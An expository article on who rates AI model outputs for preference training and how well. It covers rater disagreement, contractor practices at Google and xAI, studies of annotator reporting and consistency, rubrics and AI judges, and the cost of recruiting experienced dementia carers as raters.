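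Two carers can illustrate the method, but they are too few to measure how often learning the fact changes a choice. If 15% of carers would change their choice just from looking again and 30% would change it after learning the fact, a developer would need about 120 carers in each group to detect the difference reliably.

### Averaging the labels or keeping them apart

Averaging raters' scores works well for random error, and it also works when raters differ in strictness but agree on the order. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), the four raters had a single-rater ICC of only 0.57, yet all of them scored the AI above the human audiologists on every quality shown. Averaging their scores is therefore a safe way to tell which did better.

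Jafari and colleagues object to averaging scores when raters have different standards. If psychiatrist A gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which in the rubric means a partial disclaimer and slightly bossy advice, though neither of them thought that. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average steadier, but it could still mix incompatible standards.

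Training on preference labels can make a model almost stop writing the kind of answer a minority of raters prefers. Suppose that 60% of experienced carers prefer the tidy plan even after hearing all the facts. A reward model that fits their choices exactly scores the tidy plan 0.41 points higher. With a penalty strength (λ) of 0.1, as in the earlier calculation about shared bias, ideal training would multiply the odds of the tidy plan by about 58. A model that wrote each kind of plan half the time before training would then write the tidy kind 98% of the time, although 40% of carers prefer the other.

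But an average can sometimes be a good compromise. Suppose Ruth scores the tidy plan 5 and the plainer one 1, Daniel does the reverse, and both give a 4 to a third plan with fixed mornings and free afternoons. The third plan has the highest average, and both carers would find it acceptable. If the labels recorded only the winner of each pair, Ruth and Daniel would disagree on every pair, and a reward model would score all three plans equally.

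The alternative is to keep each group's labels apart. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that a test which keeps all of the physicians' verdicts can distinguish a model that is wrong from one whose answers match a minority view among physicians. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start and storing it with their ratings. They would also treat strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review.

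Collecting separate labels for each group costs more, because a developer with three groups needs about three times as many labels to measure each group's view as precisely as one pooled view. People may also describe their outlook inaccurately, and a group's labels can reflect its mistakes as well as its values. Separate labels also don't settle which group a model should follow, a choice that some training methods try to make explicit.

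Sometimes nobody has to choose between raters who disagree. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) recorded which mental health treatments 41 AI models recommended. It did not mark most recommendations right or wrong, because experts disagree about them, but it did include some discredited treatments, such as lobotomy, as options that a model should reject. Carers' labels could similarly rule out plans that nearly all carers consider unworkable. For the remaining plans, Ruth and Daniel's disagreement suggests that the model should first ask the family how the mother reacts when a visit is moved and how much sleep the parent can go without.

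## Who rates in practice, and what they are asked to rate

A developer can only learn from disagreements between experienced carers if some of its raters are carers. Developers publish little about whom they hire, so much of what outsiders know comes from leaked instructions, job advertisements and interviews with raters.

### Rating Gemini

In December 2024, Google changed a rule for contractors who rate answers from Gemini, its main AI model. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing a TechCrunch report on internal documents, says that under the old guideline, raters were supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", such as coding or maths. Under the new one, they could not skip prompts that need specialised knowledge. They had to rate the parts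 they understood and note that they did not know the subject. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* adds that raters could still skip in two cases, if the prompt or answer was missing or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. One contractor said they had thought skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better.

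Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood.

This reply is reasonable if the rating form separates style from accuracy. Someone who knows nothing about heart disease can still say that an answer is badly laid out, and Google can ignore that person's view of the medical content. The reply is less reassuring if the rater must also choose an overall winner. If one answer about a heart drug is easier to read but gives a dangerous dose, a rater who can judge only the layout will probably choose it, and the note will help only if somebody acts on it. Ratings that never train a model can also matter, because a company that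 uses them to compare two versions of the model may release the wrong one.

The change probably made less difference to care and household tasks, which few raters would have skipped anyway.

Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for a September 2025 article in *The Guardian*, which Casilli (2025) reposted in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. The company had generalist raters, who earned at least $16 an hour, and "super raters", who earned at least $21 and included small groups with highly specialised knowledge. Most early recruits were teachers. Others were writers, people with master's degrees in fine arts and physicists with PhDs. The number of super raters grew from 25 in 2023 to almost 2,000, but layoffs in 2025 reduced the whole workforce, including generalists, to about 1,500.

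One worker described reading a prompt and two answers, choosing the answer that best fitted the guidelines, and rating it for any violations. This is Coyne's extension model, because the worker was applying Google's standard rather than her own. When another worker started, she had 30 minutes per task to read, check and rate answers of around 500 words each. About six months later, she had 15 minutes.

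Even super raters got tasks that did not suit them. One said he received several questions a day that he was not qualified to handle, and had recently had to check answers about astrophysics and maths, of which he had "no knowledge". This is hard to reconcile with an instruction to rate only the parts one understands. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer with less than a week of training, worked on topics ranging from health and finance to housing and child development. One day she had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. That was writing rather than rating, but it suggests the company did not assign work by experience. However, all ten workers were disillusioned with the job, so their accounts can't show how common such assignments were.

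GlobalLogic also had several people rate the same answers. If they disagreed, they met to settle on a rating. One worker said the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. Meetings like this make agreement a poor measure of quality. Suppose two inexperienced raters are each right 62% of the time, independently. They will both be right on 38% of pairs, both wrong on 14% and disagree on 47%. If the more forceful rater always wins, and is no more likely to be right, the final labels will still be right 62% of the time. If the meeting instead leads to the right answer in 70% of disagreements, accuracy will rise to about 71%. The records will show perfect agreement in both cases, so a company can't use the agreement rate to tell how much the meetings helped.

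### From generalists to specialists

On 12 September 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off at least 500 "AI tutors", according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, which cites Business Insider. The tutors were generalists who labelled and explained data for training Grok, the company's AI model, and their team was then xAI's largest. The company announced that it would immediately increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold and was hiring across science, technology, engineering and maths.

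It is unclear whether the team ever grew that much. DoNews' *xAI暂停招聘AI导师，Grok专业训练策略调整* (2026), a brief on a Chinese news site, reported that xAI temporarily paused its hiring of accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians as tutors in early June 2026 because its human resources department could not process candidates in time. But the brief carries a notice that an AI model generated the text, so the pause should count as unconfirmed. A few days later, Liang (2026), in *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China*, reported that the company was recruiting Chinese tutors. If there was a pause, it was either partial or very short.

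Comedy requires no degree or licence, so if the brief is right about the comedians, xAI was willing to hire people for their practical experience rather than their education, at least when that experience came from an occupation.

Other companies specialise in finding professionals for AI developers. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a *New York Times* story about white-collar workers who teach their jobs to AI models. That averages about $133 per contractor per day. These figures show how much developers will pay for professional knowledge, but they don't show how many professionals work as preference raters, because training data includes much more than preference labels.

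OpenAI also relies on contractors. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a September 2026 report by 404 Media that "thousands and thousands" of them were helping to improve its models, and quotes a post on X that mentions 10,000 raters. 404 Media found that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

Raters who secretly use AI could undo much of the benefit of choosing them carefully. Suppose experienced carers pick the better plan 80% of the time and an AI model does so 60% of the time. If the carers pass a quarter of the pairs to the model, the accuracy of their labels falls to 75%. Carers who consult the same model will also tend to give the same answers, so its mistakes become a shared bias. Agreement between carers may then rise, and the company might think its raters were improving. If the model were better than the carers, its help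 would make the labels more accurate, but the company would be paying for lived experience it was not getting.

### Paid occupations and unpaid work

Professional knowledge is relatively easy to hire for because it usually comes with a job title. GDPval, the OpenAI test in which professionals agreed about 71% of the time, starts from a list of 44 paid occupations. Recruiting by occupation can find people who know how to prepare accounts, but not people who know how to run a household on one wage.

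Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* measures how much of the paid economy is covered by benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. It uses O\*NET, a US government database that divides jobs into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Mercor selected 29 benchmarks and had an AI model match each test question to O\*NET tasks. A task counts as covered if at least five questions match it. The benchmarks cover 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

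| Job family | Occupations covered | Occupations in total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and maths | 29 | 36 | 81% |
| Community service | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Legal | 5 | 7 | 71% |
| Education and library | 9 | 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 | 89 | 13% |
| Ten other families combined | 15 | 382 | 4% |

The last row is the totals minus Mercor's figures for twelve job families, assuming that all the figures use the same threshold. The other ten families in the standard US classification include personal care, healthcare support, cleaning and food preparation, which make up much of the paid work that most resembles caring for a relative or running a home. They also include building, farming, factory work and transport.

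Mercor has a commercial interest in this result, because gaps in coverage are a reason to buy more data and tests from companies like Mercor. It also chose the 29 benchmarks, which include some of its own, and acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is. The selection rules especially affect the results for care, because Mercor left out benchmarks that ask a model to advise a user rather than do the work itself. A test of advice for dementia carers would therefore not appear on the map. The map covers what developers test, which may differ from what they ask preference raters to judge.

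Mercor estimates that the benchmarks are more likely to cover a task if it belongs to an occupation with a larger total wage bill. For example, they cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any done by legal secretaries or court clerks. Unpaid care has no wage bill, and O\*NET doesn't list it as an occupation. If developers choose what to test by market value, they will tend to overlook unpaid care.

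The same seems likely to happen when they choose raters, although this is an inference. A recruiter who asks for degrees and job titles will learn that an applicant is a chemist, but not that she spent three years looking after her mother. The news reports mention teachers, writers, physicists, accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians. These are only examples, and some companies may well recruit carers or parents.

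Hiring raters by credential leaves it to chance whether any of them are carers. If GlobalLogic's 1,500 raters were typical of American adults, about 4% of them, or 60 people, would be providing unpaid care to someone with dementia. If the company gave a pair of dementia care plans to three raters chosen at random, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one was such a carer. Counting former carers would raise this figure, but the company could not deliberately send the pair to a current or former carer unless it had asked its raters whether they had cared for someone with dementia.

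### What papers report about their raters

Academic papers usually give more detail about raters than companies do. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,603 papers on language technology, published between 2018 and 2025 in a journal and at major conferences. The papers described 2,667 tasks in which people labelled, rated or wrote text. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details, after checking its work against 72 tasks that people had coded by hand.

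Papers gave some information about expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but mentioned rater training for only 18.7%. They reported language proficiency for 24.0% and made the instructions available for 34.1%. Papers that used people to evaluate AI outputs reported less than papers that used them to build datasets.

The figure for expertise seems to conflict with the review by Díaz and Smith because the two studies counted different things. Díaz and Smith looked for a definition of an expert, which almost half of the papers did not explicitly state. Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked for a level of expertise, such as "high" or "medium". One of their categories was for tasks that need no specialised knowledge, and the instructions to Gemini gave "binary preference judgments on everyday content" as an example. A task in this category apparently counted as having its expertise reported.

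Under this scheme, a study in which students with no dependants compared household budgets could count as reporting its raters' expertise, because a budget looks like everyday content. The scheme has entries for age, gender, nationality, country of residence, education and political orientation, but none for whether raters had been in the situation they were judging. The instructions list "self-reported relevant experience" only as an example of medium expertise, while medical and legal professionals count as high. Someone who had cared for a parent for ten years might rank below a newly qualified nurse, whatever the task.

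Expertise was also one of the hardest details to code. Two people coding the same paper chose the same category 52% of the time, with an alpha of 0.35. Kunilovskaya and colleagues think low agreement on such details is partly due to incomplete or ambiguous descriptions in the papers. The percentages may also be too high for the field as a whole, because the researchers searched for papers that mentioned human raters in their titles or abstracts, and such papers may describe raters more fully.

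### Answers from people without an opinion

A paper can describe its raters in detail without showing whether they had a real opinion about what they rated. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times often had little connection. He concluded that many had no real opinion. People may give such non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and preference raters have the added motive of being paid to choose.

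Non-attitudes, like swapped labels, weaken the data even if they are pure guesses. If 20% of the labels are coin tosses, an answer that raters with real opinions choose 80% of the time will win only 74% of the labels. More labels can make up for this. But raters without an opinion may pick whichever answer is longer or comes first, which would create a shared bias.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes in two public datasets. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes. For example, someone who said "Hello" and got a friendly greeting scored it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. One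 person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined only conflicting scores, so the 25 cases don't measure how common non-attitudes are. They also had to judge for themselves whether an answer gave people any basis for a preference. A rater who moved the slider carelessly would have left much the same record as one with no opinion.

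The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings by 100 people of how harmful it would be for an AI model to comply with various prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues gave each person an inconsistency ratio for each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected if the prompts were a random selection

The expected variance is calculated from the same person's other scores, because some people use more of the scale than others. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and recorded whether most of them scored it as harmful. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Raters with below-median inconsistency also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

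The 18.6% figure may overstate the effect. An appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be about 11%, while the two counts together would be about 18.7%, close to the published figure. Some verdicts would also flip if researchers left out a random half of the raters, but the paper doesn't report how many.

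A more basic problem is that the ratio can penalise raters for making distinctions. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about medicines, ranging from how to store them to how much would kill someone. A rater who scores them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 100 has a much higher variance than one who scores them all around 90, so the ratio could rank the more discerning rater as less consistent. This might also partly explain why "consistent" raters seemed stricter. People who know a subject well may be especially likely to make such distinctions, so a developer that filtered raters by this ratio could lose some of its best ones.

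Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether personal traits such as age, education, income, politics and experience of toxic content predicted inconsistency. None made much difference. They did not test experience of the task or situation in the prompt, so the study cannot show whether inexperienced raters give more non-attitudes.

About half of the variation in the ratio came from differences between themes, and only 11% came from general differences between people. The remaining 37% includes noise, but also any inconsistency a particular person shows on a particular subject, which is where an effect of inexperience would appear.

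Raters were also less consistent on some technical subjects. When two prompts made the same request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls in different words, 24% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, as did 22% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software and 5% for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Few of the raters can have worked in a reactor, so unfamiliarity is one possible explanation. But nearly everyone considered the Goldman Sachs questions harmless, which left little room for their scores to differ.

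Consistent raters can still lack relevant knowledge. In a small follow-up survey, Ghafouri and colleagues used an exchange in which someone in Geneva asks where to get help for ageing parents who keep falling. The AI suggests contacting the local Area Agency on Aging, but these agencies exist only in the United States. Somebody who had arranged care for a parent in Switzerland would probably notice the error, while a rater who had never looked for such help might give the answer the same high score every time.

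## Proposals for matching raters to tasks, and how they have fared

The most direct remedy for mistakes like the one about Geneva is to have people who have arranged care there rate such answers. Researchers have also proposed less direct remedies. Hardly any of these proposals has been tested by having people with and without experience of a task label the same pairs, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and from professional work such as law.

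### Sending tasks to people who know them

A company can ask its raters what kinds of tasks they have done, or test them, and route each prompt to somebody with relevant experience. It can also let raters skip prompts they don't understand. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to skip such prompts, and Google let Gemini's raters skip them until December 2024. Neither company seems to have published a comparison of labels collected with and without skipping.

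In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let 51 practising lawyers skip tasks outside their expertise. The 30 tasks, such as making an indemnity clause more favourable to a client, came from the work of large law firms. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to write answers to each task that were excellent, good or intermediate on qualities such as precision and completeness. When the lawyers compared answers from different levels, they picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. The intended level is an imperfect standard, because an answer meant to be excellent may be no better than one meant to be good. Because every lawyer could skip tasks, the study doesn't show whether skipping helped.

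The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how they recruited them. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, so a label cost about $4 or $32.

Skipping works only if raters know when they aren't competent to judge a pair. In the earlier study, readers who could not recognise AI text were nearly as confident as those who could. Raters can also lose money by skipping. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which crowd workers did 18 minutes of unpaid work, such as looking for tasks, for every paid hour. A rater who is paid per label and skips after reading two long plans isn't paid for that reading either. A company can avoid both problems by paying for skipped pairs and asking about experience in advance, so that raters don't have to assess their own competence on every pair.

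### Estimating who is reliable on what

A developer can try to infer what raters know from their labels instead of asking them. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) simulated four teachers, each with a speciality. A teacher's sensitivity to quality, the β of the rater model, was high for comparisons close to that speciality and fell with distance from it. The researchers used the teachers' choices to train a program to balance a pole on a cart and to make a simulated figure walk.

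When the program asked a random teacher each time, it averaged 396 points on the pole task and 259 on walking. When it always asked the teacher with the highest β for that comparison, it averaged 756 on the pole task and 890 on walking. There were only five runs of each kind, and the pole scores varied so much that the difference could be chance, but the improvement in walking is clear.

However, the researchers had told the program how expert each teacher was, and they point out that real expertise is not directly observable. They also found that some comparisons don't belong to any single speciality. One example might be a budget for a family paying for a grandmother's care, if one rater has run a household and another has arranged care but nobody has done both.

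A less reliable rater can sometimes be more useful to ask than a more reliable one, according to *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023). Suppose one plan is better than another by either one unit or three. A rater with a β of 5 (a higher β means a more reliable rater) will choose the better plan more than 99% of the time in both cases, so their labels barely reveal the size of the gap. A rater with a β of 0.5 will choose it 62% of the time if the gap is one unit and 82% if it is three, so the developer can estimate the gap from how often that rater errs.

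This would support using inexperienced raters only if people made mistakes solely because the options were close in quality. If raters choose the worse plan because it has a neat layout, their mistakes reflect how much they like the layout.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) added a tradeoff between consulting a rater and doing the task. Its simulated system recommended conferences to a PhD student and could give up a day's recommendation to ask a professor which kind of paper was more relevant. Systems that chose which professor to ask earned more reward than systems that got a random one. But the simulation assumed that each professor was equally reliable on every question, as many methods do according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the field. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement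 Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) instead gives every rater a separate reliability for each category of question, which would suit someone who knows a lot about dementia and little about tax.

The most relevant test with real people is by Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*. Their method trains a language model and estimates each rater's expertise at the same time, without an answer key. It assumes that the chance of a rater giving label *y* is

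e × P(y) + (1 − e) / K

where *e* is the rater's expertise, from 0 to 1, P(y) is the model's own prediction and *K* is the number of possible labels. A rater with an *e* of 0 is guessing. Training raises *e* for people whose labels the model can predict, and their labels then have more influence.

One test used Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had classified as personal attacks or not. The researchers picked the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, a model trained by their method was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 84.7% for one trained as if all workers were equally reliable. The method made almost no difference on another dataset, where trained raters were all about equally good. The reliability of raters in an ordinary pool probably varies less than in the first dataset and more than in the second.

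A method like this can fail when inexperienced raters share a bias. Suppose a carer is right on 80% of pairs and inexperienced raters are right on 62%, with independent mistakes. Two inexperienced raters will agree on 53% of pairs, and the carer will agree with each of them on 57%, so the carer has the highest average agreement. But if a surface cue misleads the inexperienced raters on a quarter of pairs, as in the earlier voting example, they will agree with one another on 57.7% of pairs and with the carer on 57.2%. A program that used only agreement rates would not rate the carer any higher than the others.

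The model's own knowledge can sometimes make the method work even when most raters are wrong. In a simulation with two-choice questions about everyday physics, two of the three raters were wrong 90% of the time, yet the largest model reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 26.3% when it weighted all raters equally. It probably had enough knowledge of physics to give the third rater more weight. A model already biased toward tidy care plans would give more weight to the wrong raters.

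A developer can guard against this by mixing in pairs for which it knows the better answer, perhaps from a trial with families. The developer would need about 40 such pairs to tell a rater who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 62% of the time. At six minutes a pair, that is four hours per rater for each subject.

### Turning experience into a rubric

People with experience can also write down what to look for, so that other people or an AI model can do the scoring. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, works this way. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and physicians wrote the rubrics for its 5,000 conversations.

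In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a good rubric helps AI judges. They collected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. People who had not seen the answers wrote a rubric for each request, usually with four to six yes-or-no questions. For example, a rubric for a walking tour for elderly people could ask whether the tour includes rest breaks, even if the request does not mention them. The table shows how often AI judges chose the answer that people had preferred.

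| AI judge | No rubric | Rubric by the judge itself | Rubric by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two questions from a human rubric. The models' rubrics often left out what mattered. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to include a request for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer based on an assumed rate of 3% scored higher.

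The researchers chose pairs that mislead judges, so these gains are probably larger than a developer would see on ordinary pairs. They also compared people with models, not carers with people who have never cared for anyone, so the study can't show how much a rubric writer's experience matters. Still, a missing interest rate is like a missing car insurance bill in a household budget, because someone has to think of the item before anyone can check for it.

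A bad rubric can make judgments less accurate than using no rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which naively generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing between answers from 55.6% to 42.9%. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that a model's rubrics for HealthBench questions only partly resembled human-written ones, but came closer when the model first saw rubrics for similar questions. A few dozen rubrics written by carers might therefore help a model write more. The carers should probably keep each rubric question simple and add an example, since *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that examples and context increased agreement between people and AI raters, while complex criteria reduced it.

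Rubrics did worse than direct comparison in the study of lawyers. When the lawyers scored answers with rubrics written by legal experts, the answer from the higher quality level got the better score only 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% when they chose between two answers. Scoring an answer took 4.73 minutes, more than twice as long as a comparison. The two answers got the same score on about three quarters of the individual criteria. The experts may have found it hard to list everything that makes legal work good.

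But much of the lawyers' advantage in direct comparisons may have come from preferring longer answers. Yang and colleagues reversed which answer in a pair was longer and had some lawyers judge the pairs again. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' margin above chance was associated with length. Without that share, the lawyers would have been right about 56% of the time, hardly better than with the rubrics. Length can still be a useful cue, since a careful legal answer may need more words to cover unusual cases.

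Rubrics can also favour whatever is easy to list. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean scored essays on a 100-point rubric, and AI essays averaged 18 points more than student essays. The AI essays did best on formal features and organisation, while student essays ranked first or tied for first on creativity and natural phrasing. A care plan could similarly earn points for listing medicines, emergency contacts and respite care even if it were impossible to follow.

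A rubric for one request that takes a carer an hour to write, at $60 an hour, costs as much as ten six-minute comparisons by the same carer. This is poor value if the developer only wants to compare two plans, but good value if an AI judge will apply the rubric to hundreds of plans during training.

### Training the raters

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the driving game described earlier to test whether people can learn to judge in a particular way. One group of ten people learned to judge drivers by the points they had scored so far, and another by regret, meaning how far a driver fell short of the best possible result. A third got no such training. Each trained group's choices fitted the method it had learned significantly better than the untrained group's choices did.

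The researchers then trained new groups on the driving game and had them judge a spaceship game. People who had learned to count points still did so, but training in regret had no clear effect on choices. The researchers suspect fatigue, because working out regret is hard and this group reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

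Changing the question takes less work than training raters. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people's choices slightly but significantly towards counting points. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" made no significant difference in the original game.

The main limitation for care plans is that the participants had learned the rules of each game, including what everything was worth, before they judged anything. Training taught them how to use knowledge they already had, which an inexperienced rater of care plans may lack.

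A company could also teach raters about the task, for example by explaining why care plans often fail. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct 61% of the time, and improved instructions raised this to 75%. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, though, and in the earlier study of emotional support, an hour of training did not close the gap between crowd workers and experts. Two hours of training at $18 an hour adds only 18 cents to each label if the rater goes on to label 200 pairs.

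### Choosing whose judgement counts

More knowledge will not settle a disagreement about values. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the developer choose whose views to use. Ghiasvand and colleagues describe it as selecting a mix of raters to represent a desired social perspective, and doing so when the model is used rather than when it is trained.

Suppose a model has learned to predict that 80% of carers and 40% of people without caring experience would choose the plainer care plan. A jury of nine carers and three others would give that plan 70% of the votes on average, and a jury of three carers and nine others would give it 50%. The developer can see how much the result depends on who is on the jury.

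To do this, the developer has to record who gave each label and collect enough labels from every group to predict its choices. Some evidence supports keeping each rater's labels separate. Ghiasvand and colleagues cite work by Davani and colleagues in which models that predicted each rater's label did better than models trained on majority votes. That work concerned subjective tasks such as detecting toxic comments, so it doesn't show that a model can predict what a carer would think of a plan.

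The objection that developers should not decide whose opinion matters would apply to averaging all the labels as well as to using a jury, because averaging gives most of the influence to whichever group is largest among the raters. With a jury, developers make that decision more openly, so other people can question it.

### Leaving the easy pairs to AI judges

People's time is expensive, so a developer can have an AI model judge most pairs of outputs and send only the hard ones to people. AI judges are already good enough for some of this work. Gehrmann notes that automatic metrics and reward models often outperform non-expert raters, and that only the best human labels can improve them further. In *iRULER* (2026), an AI judge's essay scores agreed well with those of two writing tutors (weighted kappa of 0.88 with a rubric and 0.76 without one).

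It is less clear how well AI models judge answers to questions they can't answer themselves. In the plan experiment described earlier, GPT-4o was little better than chance at picking the more helpful plan for questions it had got wrong. In *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024) had four models label financial, medical and legal texts. The best, GPT-4o, matched the experts' labels 67.8% of the time. They describe the models as 32% to 43% behind human experts, but the experts scored 100% by definition because their labels were the answer key.

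Both results are out of date as measures of ability because current models can answer many more questions than GPT-4o could. A stronger model will probably be able to judge more pairs, but its mistakes may be hardest to notice on the pairs it still can't judge.

Newer judges also make mistakes in applying rubrics. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer did not provide it, then chose that answer for its better explanation. An experienced carer's rubric won't help much if the judge lets good writing make up for a dangerous gap in a care plan.

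The larger difficulty is knowing which pairs are hard. Suppose an AI judge labels the 70% of pairs on which it reports high confidence, and carers, who are right 80% of the time, label the rest. If 90% of the judge's labels are correct, overall accuracy will be 87%, better than the carers alone, and the carers will need to see only 30% of the pairs. But if only 75% of the judge's labels are correct, overall accuracy will be 76.5%, worse than sending every pair to the carers.

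The developer can find out which case it is in by also sending carers a random sample of the pairs the judge was sure about. If the carers' mistakes are independent of the judge's, they will agree with the judge on 74% of these pairs in the first case and 65% in the second. A sample of 350 pairs, costing $2,100 at $6 each, would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart.

### Checking experience that has no certificate

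Most of these proposals need at least some people who have done the task. A nurse can show a licence, but a daughter who looked after her mother for three years usually has no similar proof. The methods below are ordinary ways of screening people, but no study seems to have tested them on preference raters.

Applicants asked "Have you cared for someone with dementia?" can guess which answer leads to work, so it is better to give them a long list of experiences, such as keeping bees, moving abroad or running a household on one wage, and ask them to tick those they have had. Recruiters can then ask how long they did it and how recently. Written accounts are weaker evidence than they used to be, because an AI model can invent a convincing one, so a ten-minute conversation may be worth the extra cost.

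A company can also give applicants a short scenario test. Carers who are not applying could agree on the better plan in each of 20 pairs, and applicants would have to choose correctly in at least 15. An applicant who chooses correctly 80% of the time would have about an 80% chance of passing, compared with about 17% for one who chooses correctly 62% of the time.

Such a test is not enough if few applicants have the experience. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 applicants have cared for someone with dementia, similar to the estimated 4% of American adults who are doing so now. About 32 of them would pass, along with 160 of the other 960, so only one in six of those who passed would be a carer. If the company first asked about experience and 5% of those without it falsely claimed to have it, 88 people would take the test. About 32 carers and eight others would pass, so four in five of those who passed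 would be carers.

Recruiting through carers' groups would raise the share of carers before any screening. However, the recruits could have learned the same advice from one another, and this approach would miss carers too busy to join a group. Companies may already employ more carers than they realise. Díaz and colleagues report that crowd work attracts parents who need to fit work around childcare and people whose health keeps them at home.

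Recruiting a demographic group instead, to save effort, would be a mistake. Suppose 5% of women and 3% of men are caring for someone with dementia. A company that hired only women would exclude every man with that experience and raise the share of carers among its raters only from 4% to 5%.

Small pools are another difficulty because each rater's personal habits have a large influence on the data. With 20 carers labelling 500 pairs each, the 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 196 independent labels, using the earlier formula for groups of raters and a correlation of 0.1 between labels by the same person. With 200 carers labelling 50 pairs each, they are equivalent to about 1,700.

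A company that wants many carers as raters will have to offer them better terms than crowd workers usually get. Díaz and colleagues cite studies that put the median wage of crowd workers at about $2 an hour, and a survey in which 94% had done work that the client rejected or did not pay for. Someone who gives up a free evening to judge care plans is unlikely to stay on those terms. It may also be unfair to pay a nurse $60 an hour and a daughter $18 for the same knowledge of what goes wrong at bath time.

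A rater's experience often includes someone else's private information. For example, a daughter may have to reveal her mother's diagnosis to say that she has cared for her. The company can keep a simple label, such as "dementia care, within five years", and delete the details. Even that label may identify someone in a small pool, so the company should store it separately from names and never publish it with individual ratings. Raters should also be able to decline particular subjects without losing work, since judging advice on leaving a violent partner may distress someone who has left one.

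### A budget for the care plans

Whether matching saves money depends mostly on how good the inexperienced raters are. If a comparison takes six minutes, an inexperienced rater paid $18 an hour costs $1.80 per pair, and a carer paid $60 an hour costs $6. The carer is right 80% of the time. In the earlier majority-vote calculation, inexperienced raters who were each right 62% of the time needed 13 votes to beat the carer's accuracy, which would cost $23.40 per pair.

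| Raters | Each is right | Number voting | Majority is right | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 80% | 1 | 80% | $6.00 |
| Inexperienced, independent mistakes | 62% | 13 | 81.5% | $23.40 |
| Inexperienced, independent mistakes | 72% | 3 | 80.9% | $5.40 |
| Inexperienced, shared bias | 72% on average | 7 | 79.3% | $12.60 |

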